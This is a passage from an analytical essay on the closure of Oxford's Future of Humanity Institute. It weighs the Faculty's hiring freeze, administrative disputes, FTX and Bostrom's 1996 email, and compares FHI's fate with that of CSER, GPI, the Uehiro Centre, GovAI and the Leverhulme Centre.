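"Democratising Risk" doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that a CSER researcher could publish something that senior people in the field wanted to suppress. But Habryka accused CSER of conforming to academic fashion, and plenty of humanities professors would welcome an attack on techno-utopians. A better test would be a paper that CSER's researchers published although it embarrassed Cambridge, or one that they dropped because the board disliked it. The board's minutes might show such a case, if Cambridge ever released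 them.

The centres can also be compared by how far their ideas have spread. Sandberg credits FHI with more than ten concepts, including "information hazards", true information that could cause harm if it spread, and the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to act when the others would hold back. The list slightly overstates FHI's contribution, since Bostrom was writing about existential risk and astronomical waste before FHI existed. Even so, it would be hard to make an equally long list for CSER. This supports Habryka's view that FHI was the more original centre, but it is weak evidence that CSER gave anything up. CSER was younger and smaller, and mostly set out to assess risks and advise on them, so it would have produced fewer new concepts anyway.

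## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford closed FHI in two stages. In 2020 its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring and fundraising, and in late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Nobody from the Faculty has publicly explained either decision. FHI's former staff agree that relations had been bad for years, but they disagree about who was at fault. Two scandals, the collapse of FTX and a racist email Bostrom had sent in 1996, damaged FHI's reputation in its last years. Both broke about two years or more after the 2020 freeze, so neither can have caused it.

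### Early friction

When Ó hÉigeartaigh became an administrator at FHI in 2011, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked whatever they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure or tell someone who needed to know, and its failure to do so had been causing the head of administration a lot of extra work. The two began meeting monthly to go through FHI's plans. After that, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls, the head of administration regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

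Ó hÉigeartaigh's account reflects well on him, but a colleague who disagrees with him about the blame supports it in outline. Carrick Flynn, who had three and a half years' experience of FHI, wrote on the EA Forum that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped keep the institute alive through "careful and difficult relationship management with the faculty". Flynn had to do the same work, and compares it to being caught between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder, presumably FHI's own management and Oxford respectively.

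The university had many small grievances. According to Ough, it criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. The sum must have been small, but an administrator who kept dealing with such things could reasonably conclude that FHI did not care how much work it created for others.

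FHI's staff had their own grievances. Flynn, the administrator, needed 308 emails to get one small grant released, and insists that he is not exaggerating. This is good evidence that Oxford's system was slow but weaker evidence that the Faculty was hostile, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the emails resulted from obstruction rather than, say, a missing form. A former member of staff told Ough that, on another occasion, the Faculty moved so slowly that FHI lost someone it had wanted to hire.

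Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Oxford behaved very badly at times, though not far outside what one should expect of a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom had chosen to put FHI there and had benefited from Oxford's reputation, especially in the early years, so Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks he should have either learned to work within its constraints or moved the institute elsewhere.

### Growth and a new chair

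Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Timpson declined to comment. In the same year, FHI won its largest grant and launched the Research Scholars Programme and its doctoral scholarships, which sharply increased the Faculty's workload. Staff may therefore have blamed the new chair for tension that the extra work caused. Monthly meetings might have been enough for FHI in 2012, but they would probably have been too few for an institute with about 40 staff, most of them on contracts that had to be advertised and processed every two or three years.

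After the closure, there was also gossip that FHI's growth had contributed. One person had heard that the trouble came largely from FHI's attempts to expand through its AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, which meant hiring many junior people. Somebody else replied that this was misleading, or at best a small part of the explanation. One insider compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole, and thought that FHI should have expanded its relationships along with its staff.

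Bostrom told Ough that in 2019 or 2020 FHI faced a growing number of limits and procedures, with "everything instituted to throw sand into the gears". He clearly believes the rules were meant to obstruct FHI, but a faculty that merely thought FHI careless might have introduced many of the same rules to protect itself.

Some FHI staff saw the danger in advance. One participant told Ough that the list of threats they drew up in 2019 included the hiring freeze. But FHI's own accounts date the freeze to 2020, and Ough writes that it came as a shock. The participant may have mixed up the list with later events, or the Faculty may have imposed a shorter freeze before the main one, which would fit Sandberg's mention of "hiring freezes" in the plural.

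### The pandemic grant

The most serious loss that FHI's staff blame on the bureaucracy came in the first year of the pandemic. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. According to Sandberg, the project reached 10,000 users a day and gave officials from several governments custom analysis. Kulveit wanted to extend it to the whole world with medium-range forecasts that could warn of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay.

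The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire software engineers from outside. The expansion never happened, and FHI's staff believe that delays like this one led to deaths. They may be right, but that depends on whether governments would have acted on the forecasts, which nobody can know.

Kulveit's explanation is milder than the claim that Oxford set out to harm FHI. He told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he began to worry about other risks FHI studied. If he is right, FHI's problem in this case was trying to do emergency work inside an institution not set up for it, and a friendly faculty with the same procedures would probably have lost the grant too.

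### The freeze

Ough writes that the university imposed the freeze in late 2020, but according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing notice and Sandberg's report, the Faculty imposed it. The difference matters because the Faculty had been irritated with FHI for years, while the university's central managers were presumably much less so. The Faculty is more likely, since Sandberg was at FHI at the time, but it may have needed approval from higher up in the university.

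The hiring ban was occasionally relaxed after negotiation, according to Ough, and one researcher who received an offer in late 2020 was able to start in October 2021. But there were too few exceptions to replace the people who left. If everyone at FHI had been on a three-year contract, and the Faculty had replaced and renewed no one from the end of 2020, the last person would have left by the end of 2023. The Faculty evidently did extend some contracts, since a few long-serving researchers were still there in 2024, but FHI could hardly have survived many more years of the ban.

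Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures that came with it were designed to throttle FHI's work. Another suggestion, that FHI was simply caught up in a university-wide hiring pause at the start of the pandemic, does not fit the facts well. A former FHI researcher pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar centre in the same faculty and building, kept hiring. Pandemic cost-cutting also would not explain why the Faculty stopped FHI from raising money, which a university short of funds would want it to do.

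The freeze was therefore aimed at FHI, but it is unclear what triggered it, and only the Faculty could explain. After the closure, the philosopher Richard Chappell called the ban on fundraising "extremely unusual" and wondered whether academic politics had led Oxford to harm itself financially. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked instead what had gone wrong at FHI to make the Faculty take such an unusual step, and why nobody had managed to fix it in the two or three years that followed.

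A ban on fundraising makes some sense if the Faculty was worried mainly about administrative work rather than money. Every new grant to FHI meant more contracts, purchases and reports for administrators who were already struggling, and refusing grants was the surest way to limit that work. Sandberg attributes FHI's slow spending of its 2018 grant partly to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring. But the Faculty could also have asked the donor to pay for more administrators. There is no public sign that it did, though Open Philanthropy did later pay for FHI's administration through a charity outside the university.

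### Going to the vice-chancellor

At some point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that this was not well received. The Faculty's philosophers would have seen FHI's largest donor, a rich American foundation, asking their most senior manager to overrule them.

Ough does not date the approach, but he describes it between the failed pandemic grant and a resignation in August 2021, which suggests that it came during the freeze or shortly before. If the freeze had already begun, FHI was probably trying to get it lifted; otherwise, the approach may have helped to provoke it. Neither the vice-chancellor's office nor Open Philanthropy has described the conversation publicly, and the staff who told Ough about it may have known of it only at second hand.

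### From the letter to the review

Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021 made things worse once it reached the Faculty, which was not his doing. In it he criticised Bostrom's management and apparently blamed an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty" for FHI's inability to hire or raise money. Bostrom told Ough that the letter "set us back administratively by about a year", which implies that he had expected some improvement in 2021. But the letter can only have confirmed what the Faculty already thought, since the freeze was then at least several months old.

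In early 2022 the Faculty formally reviewed FHI. The researcher who had joined in October 2021 wrote about the review that year on the Effective Altruism Forum. When another participant suggested that Oxford was probably reviewing all its departments, he replied that he was quite confident the review covered only FHI, and that an email from the Faculty had given him the same impression. He never heard the outcome. The review is probably the most useful document that outsiders have not seen, because it would show what the Faculty objected to before the scandals.

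By then FHI was also losing people for reasons unrelated to the Faculty. The same researcher went part-time after a few months because he wanted to work somewhere with a more cohesive strategy and more concrete projects. He later resigned, citing FHI's lack of management. His views and concern for his reputation also made him unwilling to be associated with it. He had only known FHI since the freeze, so he may have mistaken its struggles for its normal condition. But Cotton-Barratt had also criticised the management, after several years there.

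When Tanya Singh left in June 2022, FHI's staff had shrunk to its size when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Sandberg records that FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year. Seminars became rarer. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death".

### FTX

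For a few months in 2022, FHI's staff had reason to hope that money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, would make their quarrel with the Faculty matter less. People from Trajan House, including some from FHI, were travelling to and from the Bahamas, where he and his allies were planning large donations to protect the long-term future. Hammond remembers the mood as buoyant, though Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers.

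FTX's collapse damaged FHI mostly by association. When Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported the institute's closure, it mentioned Bankman-Fried's friendship with the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism whom it described as closely linked to FHI. Ough invites readers to imagine the philosophers' disgruntlement but quotes none of them, and there is no public evidence that FTX changed the Faculty's plans. The collapse did end any hope that a very rich donor would rescue FHI.

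Cambridge does not seem to have held FTX against CSER. A year after the exchange collapsed, the university put CSER into its new Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the Vice-Chancellor praised the result. So a large British university could still be proud of research on existential risk when effective altruism's reputation was at its lowest. CSER was also less exposed than FHI, because its founders were better known for other things and it did not share a building with the movement's main charity. It had links to the movement through its work and some of its funders, but few newspaper readers would have connected it with Bankman-Fried.

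### The email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996, at the age of 23, to a mailing list for transhumanists. In a discussion about offensive ways of putting things, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, that he liked the bluntness of the sentence and that he thought it was true. He then used a racist slur to show how he thought most people would hear it. According to Cherwell, he published the email because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism who had become one of its harshest critics, had found the email. Sandberg posted the document on Twitter because Bostrom does not use the site.

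In the apology, Bostrom (2023) called the email idiotic and offensive and said he completely repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in skills, and that whether genes contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and others took the email and the apology together as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some of FHI's own staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague told Ough that it was "insensitive". Bostrom had plainly condemned what he wrote in 1996, but a philosopher who had published a book on human enhancement could have expected readers to notice that he left the question about genes open.

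The university told Cherwell that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and that it and the Faculty were investigating. A student told the paper that the email had tainted her experience of Oxford. Bostrom was suspended until the investigation ended. A former member of staff told Ough that, contrary to his reputation, Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules". That is hard to reconcile with the stories about risk assessments and Gmail, unless he followed the rules that applied to him personally but let his institute neglect those he thought pointless.

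The investigation cleared Bostrom on the main charge. On his website he quotes a letter of 10 August 2023 in which the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology sincere. He chose and shortened the extract, so the letter may also contain criticism, but the university has had plenty of time to object to the quotation. He went back to work, and a few months later the Faculty decided not to renew the institute's last contracts.

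The table sets out which of these events could have influenced the two decisions.

| Event | Date | Could it have led to the freeze of 2020? | Could it have influenced the decision of late 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes over procedure | From before 2011 | Yes | Yes |
| New Faculty chair | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| FHI's rapid growth | 2018–2019 | Yes | Less likely, as FHI had shrunk |
| Open Philanthropy's approach to the vice-chancellor | Unclear | Perhaps | Yes |
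| Cotton-Barratt's letter | August 2021 | No | Yes |
| Faculty's review of FHI | Early 2022 | No | Yes |
| Collapse of FTX | November 2022 | No | Yes |
| Publication of Bostrom's email | January 2023 | No | Yes, despite the finding in his favour |

### Attempts to save FHI

In FHI's last years, its senior staff considered four ways out of the institute's difficulties. The most modest was to hand the management to a chief executive, which would have met Cotton-Barratt's criticisms and might have worked in 2018. But by 2022 FHI could not hire or raise money, and a chief executive would also have had to win back a Faculty that had little reason to trust a promise of better behaviour.

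Joining one of Oxford's colleges or moving to the Faculty of Physics would have let FHI keep the Oxford name and leave the hostile Faculty of Philosophy, but either move required a new host willing to take it. Staff suspected that Philosophy sabotaged the move to Physics, but no one has produced evidence of this. Physics could have backed out for its own reasons, since it would have taken on another department's dispute and, depending on when the talks took place, perhaps the controversy over Bostrom's email.

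The fourth option was to leave the university. FHI's AI governance team had left in 2021, which Sandberg says was to escape the Faculty's restrictions, and was doing well. FHI also had a charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, that could in principle have received its money. The staff stayed because they valued being part of Oxford. The university's name helped them get access to people in government, and in FHI's early days it had made it easier for people to take strange ideas seriously. By 2022 FHI's researchers were well known and probably needed the name less than they thought. Some of them, including Ord, later worked together at Forethought, a nonprofit in the city unconnected to the university.

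Bostrom may have been preparing to leave in any case. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he became principal researcher after FHI, dates from August 2023, the month the university cleared him, and a former FHI staff member was its director. Bostrom may have set it up only as a precaution, but the timing suggests that by then he did not expect FHI to last.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had moved to Cambridge's CSER years before, writes that he was also working with Oxford to find solutions as late as 2022. He does not say what they were or who turned them down. His efforts to help FHI show how close the two centres had remained, and make it harder to dismiss his criticism of Bostrom as a rival's view.

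### The closure

In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk in Trajan House, told him that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. Hammond told Ough that he was not surprised to hear it this way. The Faculty had announced months earlier that it would not renew the contracts, but staff had been in what he called a "weird limbo", and apparently nobody had told him when the institute would shut.

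Bostrom, who was working on a book in a chalet in the Alps, told Ough that the news came as a relief because he had imagined that the Faculty would "let us bleed out". Staff and friends held a wake at an Oxford pub, the Holly Bush, where Ord said in his eulogy that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. That describes the closure better than the freeze. By 2024 FHI had lost most of its staff, its reputation had suffered twice and its director had been suspended for months, and any of these might have been enough to close an institute in good standing. When the freeze began in 2020, FHI had money and a bestselling book, and the pandemic had borne out one of its main warnings.

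Oxford gave two versions of its public statement. It told Cherwell that it had taken "the difficult decision" to close the institute, and it thanked the research team. When Ough asked detailed questions, the university sent a different short text instead of answering them. In it, Oxford said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. In both versions, Oxford acknowledged FHI's contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere at the university were likely to continue the work. Neither version contains any criticism of FHI's research or its director.

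Bostrom told Ough that the university gave a more specific reason, that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. He also says that when he asked about the email, the university told him the email had played no part. Oxford has not disputed his account. The account is second-hand, but Bostrom had little to gain from inventing such a mundane explanation.

Lack of capacity would have been a better reason for closing FHI in 2020 than in 2023. At its peak FHI made a great deal of work for the Faculty, but by the end it had few staff left and wasn't recruiting. Most of its own administrators had also gone, though, so more of the remaining work would have fallen on the Faculty. Less than four months after the closure, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the same Faculty. This suggests that the Faculty could find capacity for a centre it wanted, although the stated reason could still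 be true, because a new laboratory can bring its own money and a clean record.

The university's denial that the email contributed to the closure is only partly credible. The freeze was already more than two years old when the email became public, so FHI was in serious trouble even without the email. But an employer that has just cleared someone of racism has a strong reason to deny that the matter played a part in closing his institute. I think the email mainly affected FHI's possible rescuers, who could now expect bad publicity if they took it in.

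### Who was to blame

Most of the people who have argued about the blame worked at FHI, and they saw different parts of the story.

| Witness | Time at FHI | There when the freeze began? | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2005–2024 | Yes | The Faculty's rules and obstruction |
| Sandberg | 2006–2024 | Yes | The Faculty's bureaucracy, though FHI neglected the relationship |
| Cotton-Barratt | Until August 2021 | Yes | A bad relationship that Bostrom had neglected |
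| Flynn | Three and a half years | Unclear | Oxford |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Four years from 2011 | No | Bostrom's handling of the Faculty |

Flynn puts his view most bluntly: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." He describes a struggle of several years in which the administrators' efforts to protect the institute damaged their health, their family lives and sometimes their careers. He did this work himself, so his account of the struggle deserves a lot of weight. But his experience of the bureaucracy doesn't show why it was so slow, and he does not explain what the Faculty wanted. He also acknowledges that he and Ó hÉigeartaigh differ only in how they divide the blame, and urges others to take the opposing view seriously.

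Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that Bostrom's poor management of the relationship with Oxford would turn out to be the largest single cause of the closure. He called it "garden variety incompetence", which was harsher than he intended. He had copied the phrase from someone else's list of possible explanations, where it was perhaps the only one that didn't blame Oxford. He later wrote that he would have put it differently in another context, but he stood by the claim. In his account, FHI treated every disagreement as a battle to win, which used up the goodwill it needed for the things that mattered.

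He also objected to how FHI praised its administrators. He wrote that colleagues admired them for working absurd hours when somebody should have fixed the situation that made those hours necessary. Flynn, too, did not want others to copy the sacrifices. FHI was spending a good deal of its time on the quarrel, and some of that was under its control.

Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI about five years before the freeze, which weakens his account. He acknowledges that by then the friction was probably too entrenched for his monthly meetings to have worked. He compares the later relationship to a failing marriage, in which each side sees the other's actions in the worst possible light, and he thinks this made both behave badly. He has first-hand evidence that the relationship was once repairable, but his explanation of why it later failed is an informed guess.

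Sandberg's admission is the most useful because he was at FHI throughout and is loyal to Bostrom. Although he blames the Faculty for suffocating FHI, he writes in a section on FHI's failures that it "did not invest enough in university politics". He adds that FHI several times made serious missteps in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. He recommends finding friendly local "translators", a role much like the one Ó hÉigeartaigh had filled for FHI between 2011 and 2015.

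No one has given the Faculty's side in public, and it could considerably change how the blame should be divided. The Faculty may have had complaints far more serious than the one about a SIM card, or its objections may have been as petty as FHI's staff believe. On the available evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that FHI could have avoided the breakdown with fairly modest effort in its first decade. That does not excuse the Faculty for letting an institute with money and a willing donor run down for three years. The only process outsiders know about is a review whose findings the Faculty never published.

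### Did CSER face a comparable shock?

There is no public record of Cambridge freezing CSER's recruitment, barring it from raising money or suspending its head. The worst public argument involving one of its researchers, over "Democratising Risk", was with people in the field, not with the university. In July 2023, while Bostrom was still suspended, CSER appointed Connelly as director. In November, at about the time Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy was giving up on FHI, Cambridge launched the institute that now houses CSER.

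CSER was partly lucky. Nobody dug up an offensive old email by one of its heads, and a centre can do little to prevent such a discovery. Its heads were also much less famous than Bostrom, so fewer people had a reason to look for such an email.

Luck in 2022 and 2023 cannot be the main difference, because the freeze came first. The years to compare are 2018 to 2020, when FHI was growing quickly and its relations with its host were breaking down. At CSER in those years, Rhodes took over from Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director without public dispute, and the centre kept sending its Management Board a report every six months.

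## What happened to similar centres at the same universities?

FHI shared its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how people can do the most good, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had early ties to FHI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was part of FHI until it left the university in 2021. In Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has worked alongside CSER since 2016. If FHI's host was the whole problem, GPI and the Uehiro Centre should have run into trouble as well.

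| Centre | Host | Main funder | Director's position | Teaching | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Open Philanthropy | Founder, throughout | No degree | Closed April 2024 |
| GPI | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Open Philanthropy, as far as is known | Oxford philosopher, then an economist on leave from Toronto | Predoctoral programme and summer fellowships | Closed July 2025 |
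| Uehiro Centre | Faculty of Philosophy, then Oxford's Humanities Division | Uehiro Foundation | Oxford professors | Graduate scholarships | Became an endowed institute in October 2024 |
| GovAI | FHI, then none | Open Philanthropy and several others | Oxford associate professor, then a full-time head | Short fellowships | Independent since 2021 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Institute for Technology and Humanity, Cambridge, since 2023 | £10m Leverhulme grant | Also co-directs the host institute | Two master's degrees | Open |
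| CSER | Institute for Technology and Humanity, Cambridge, since 2023 | Unclear | Initially a one-year post | Master's, with a doctorate from 2027 | Open |

### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. It had the same host and main donor as FHI and, later, the same building. It also shared much of FHI's outlook, and by the end of its first year its researchers had decided to focus on longtermism.

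The Faculty treated GPI very differently from FHI. GPI kept recruiting during FHI's freeze, and by late 2021 it had 15 full-time researchers, according to its own review of that year. Somebody in an online discussion suggested that an outside charity was hiring people for GPI to get round the Faculty. A former FHI researcher replied that, as far as he knew, the university employed most or all of them.

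The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was also closer than FHI to the FTX scandal, because GPI lists Bankman-Fried's friend William MacAskill among its staff. It stayed open for more than two and a half years after the exchange collapsed. If the Faculty had wanted to distance itself from Bankman-Fried's friends, GPI would have been the more obvious centre to close.

In a footnote to his article, Ough describes GPI as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and its publication list supports him. GPI's researchers wrote about some very odd questions, such as how to add up value in an infinite universe and whether we should expect to be living in a simulation, but they published in *Erkenntnis*, *Noûs*, *Ethics* and other well-known philosophy journals.

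They also criticised FHI's favourite arguments in the ordinary academic way. In 2023 David Thorstad published a challenge to the astronomical value of reducing existential risk in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. The problem shows up in a simple model. Suppose that humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

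*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Removing all of this century's risk would raise the value to *v*/*r*, a gain of exactly *v*. So a century of perfect safety is worth only one extra century of human life, however high the risk is. Bostrom's much larger payoff requires the risk to fall later to a very low level and stay there. Members of a philosophy faculty can easily see the merit of an argument like this, whether or not they care about extinction.

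The Faculty alone therefore does not explain the freeze, since it tolerated GPI, which had the same donor as FHI and many of the same interests. But GPI had fewer than half as many people as FHI at its peak, and they were mostly philosophers and economists, so it must have made much less work for the administrators. The Faculty may have minded FHI's behaviour, its size or both.

### Why did the Global Priorities Institute close?

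Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. Its closing page lists achievements including 20 academic workshops and a programme that sent young economists on to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, but gives no reason for the closure. Oxford does not seem to have given one either. The cause could have been problems with funding, staff or its host.

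Money is a plausible cause. GPI depended on Open Philanthropy for a large part of its income, as FHI did. At some point after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants for GPI's operating costs, worth £2,395,000 together. It sent them through the university and the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that had also handled money for FHI's administration. Open Philanthropy had evidently not lost interest in GPI when FTX collapsed. But at the £60,000 per researcher guessed earlier for FHI and CSER, 15 researchers would cost £900,000 a year, not counting administrators. Even if GPI could have spent both grants on salaries, they would have lasted less than three years. Open Philanthropy may have decided not to give more, though there is no public sign of that.

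GPI may also have had trouble keeping a director. Hilary Greaves, its founder, led it until 2022 and is still a professor of philosophy at Oxford. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, was on leave from the University of Toronto. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she would still go back in the autumn to teach. Both directors had secure jobs to return to, which gave the institute a weaker hold on them. CSER also lost a director, Matthew Connelly, to his old university, but it found a successor within a few months.

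There is little evidence that the Faculty forced GPI out. FHI complained of administrative headwinds in its closing notice, while GPI's page contains no complaint. This is only weak evidence that GPI wasn't forced out, because researchers who hope to stay in academic philosophy have good reason to leave politely. The Faculty lost FHI, the Uehiro Centre and GPI within 16 months, which suggests it may have tired of hosting such centres, but it can't have been against all of them, because it took on a new AI laboratory in 2024.

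The London School of Economics has a new Global Priorities Research Group with a mission close to GPI's, led by Andreas Mogensen, who was on GPI's staff. In *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, LSE advertised two posts with four years of funding each. With 30% added to the advertised salaries for pensions and taxes, the posts would cost roughly half a million pounds in total. Since another university with a strong philosophy department was willing to host similar work, GPI probably closed because of something particular to the institute, its funding or Oxford, rather than a general loss of interest in the subject.

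The most likely explanation for GPI's closure seems to be some combination of money and people. If so, it should make us less confident that FHI would have survived by getting along better with Oxford. GPI published in respected journals and had no public quarrel with the university, yet it lasted seven and a half years, much less than FHI. An Oxford centre that depends on one donor's short grants seems to be vulnerable even when it meets the university's expectations.

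### The Uehiro Centre

The Uehiro Centre had steadier funding. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2025), the philosopher Julian Savulescu persuaded the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese nonprofit, to set up a centre for practical ethics at Oxford. It opened in 2003, and the foundation supported it for the next 21 years. The Faculty housed it throughout, even though Savulescu was interested in human enhancement, the contentious subject that FHI started with. I know of no public dispute between the Faculty and the centre.

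On 1 October 2024 the university replaced the centre with a larger Uehiro Oxford Institute, with the philosopher Roger Crisp as its first director. Oxford Humanities (2024) announced that a gift from the foundation would pay for research fellowships, senior appointments and graduate scholarships. The institute advises groups that face ethical problems.

The new institute belongs to Oxford's Humanities Division instead of the Faculty of Philosophy. According to Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024), the move reflects the need for several disciplines to work together on ethical questions. This may be the only reason, because the Uehiro Oxford Institute still describes its links with the Faculty as especially close. FHI's senior staff had wanted roughly the same thing, to leave the Faculty and keep the Oxford name. Oxford allowed the Uehiro Centre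 to do this less than six months after FHI closed. The Uehiro Centre was in a much better position to ask, because it had two decades of apparently good relations behind it and a donor about to make a large gift.

It also matters that the foundation offered an endowment, which a university invests so that it can spend the returns every year. Open Philanthropy committed just under £10 million to FHI in 2018, to spend over three years. If it had given the same sum as an endowment, and Oxford had spent 4% of it a year, FHI would have had almost £400,000 a year indefinitely, about its average annual budget in its first decade. That could not have paid for 40 people, but it could have paid for the small group of odd thinkers that Bostrom started with. They would still have needed the Faculty to renew their contracts, but the Faculty could not have cut off their funding by stopping them from raising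 money.

The foundation has also funded doctoral students in the humanities at St Anne's, a self-governing Oxford college. So people in several parts of the university now have a reason to stay on good terms with the foundation. FHI's scholarships for doctoral students in other departments could have had a similar effect, but the money for them stopped when FHI's grants ended.

The institute recently changed directors for the first time. Thomas Douglas became interim director on 1 October 2026, after Crisp's term ended, according to Oxford Humanities' *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. The interim appointment suggests that the university is still looking for a permanent successor, but because the institute is endowed, the search need not be quick.

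### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI grew out of a research programme at Oxford and an earlier group at Yale. Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018, when he was an associate professor at Oxford. Sandberg says it left the university to escape the Faculty's restrictions. GovAI's own announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a different reason. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior job. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and that it could not remain an Oxford centre unless he could. The announcement mentions a nonprofit's lighter administrative burden only as background.

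Both explanations are probably true. Dafoe's job offer explains the timing, and the freeze explains why nobody tried harder to find a new Oxford director. The announcement may also have been tactful, since five FHI colleagues who were likely to help run the new organisation were still waiting for the university's approval.

GovAI quickly gained the freedom that FHI lacked. Its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its 2021 annual report that leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and designing programmes. It raised $3.8 million during the move, while FHI was still banned from fundraising. Its donors included Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. It also planned an annual conference and research prizes.

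When GovAI relaunched, it also advertised for a chief of staff to take over important duties, most of which the director was then doing. FHI had relied on a handful of administrators, but GovAI later built a larger administration. Its staff list includes at least 15 people in recruitment, personnel, operations and executive support, five of whom work on hiring or on the systems behind it.

The move had drawbacks. GovAI gave up its formal place at Oxford, where it had been building connections with the politics and computer science departments. A year earlier, it had reported that these were increasingly productive. It also needed a legal home while it set itself up, and the Centre for Effective Altruism provided one. That tied GovAI more closely to the effective altruism movement just before FTX brought the movement into disrepute.

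GovAI also lost most of its founder's time, and one reader asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies independently if an employee of one was helping to lead it. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision concerned, and it stated on its website that it did not accept money from private companies. Dafoe was first going to be a co-leader but instead became president, an advisory role. The concern was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now that he is only an affiliate.

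Most of these losses were temporary. GovAI stayed in Trajan House, a short walk from the FHI colleagues it had just left, and Garfinkel kept his FHI post at first. GovAI's success shows that the research could attract staff and donors without Oxford's name, but we can't tell from it who was to blame for FHI's difficulties. GovAI left the Faculty and Bostrom's management at the same time, and could have benefited from leaving either.

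### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The Leverhulme Centre opened in Cambridge in 2016 with a £10 million grant, about ten times CSER's estimated annual spending in 2025. It has remained close to CSER, and Whittlestone worked at both. It is still open as one of the three centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was probably the safer of the two Cambridge centres for most of this time. It had one large grant while CSER was assembling many smaller ones, it began teaching four years before CSER, and its head became the first director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Cambridge kept CSER even though it had none of these advantages before 2023. This is mild evidence that CSER's hosts were tolerant, since they did not require a centre to be well funded or to teach a degree.

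But Cambridge has no closed centre to compare with FHI or GPI. Both of its centres survived under similar hosts, so their survival doesn't show whether the hosts were unusually patient or the centres unusually easy to host. Some of the same people also ran both centres, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate.

The Leverhulme Centre may soon provide a better test. If its founding grant was meant to last about ten years, it is running out now. Fees from the centre's two master's degrees should help, but are unlikely to replace £1 million a year of research money. The centre's head, Stephen Cave, also shares control of the Institute, which could help the centre if it runs short.
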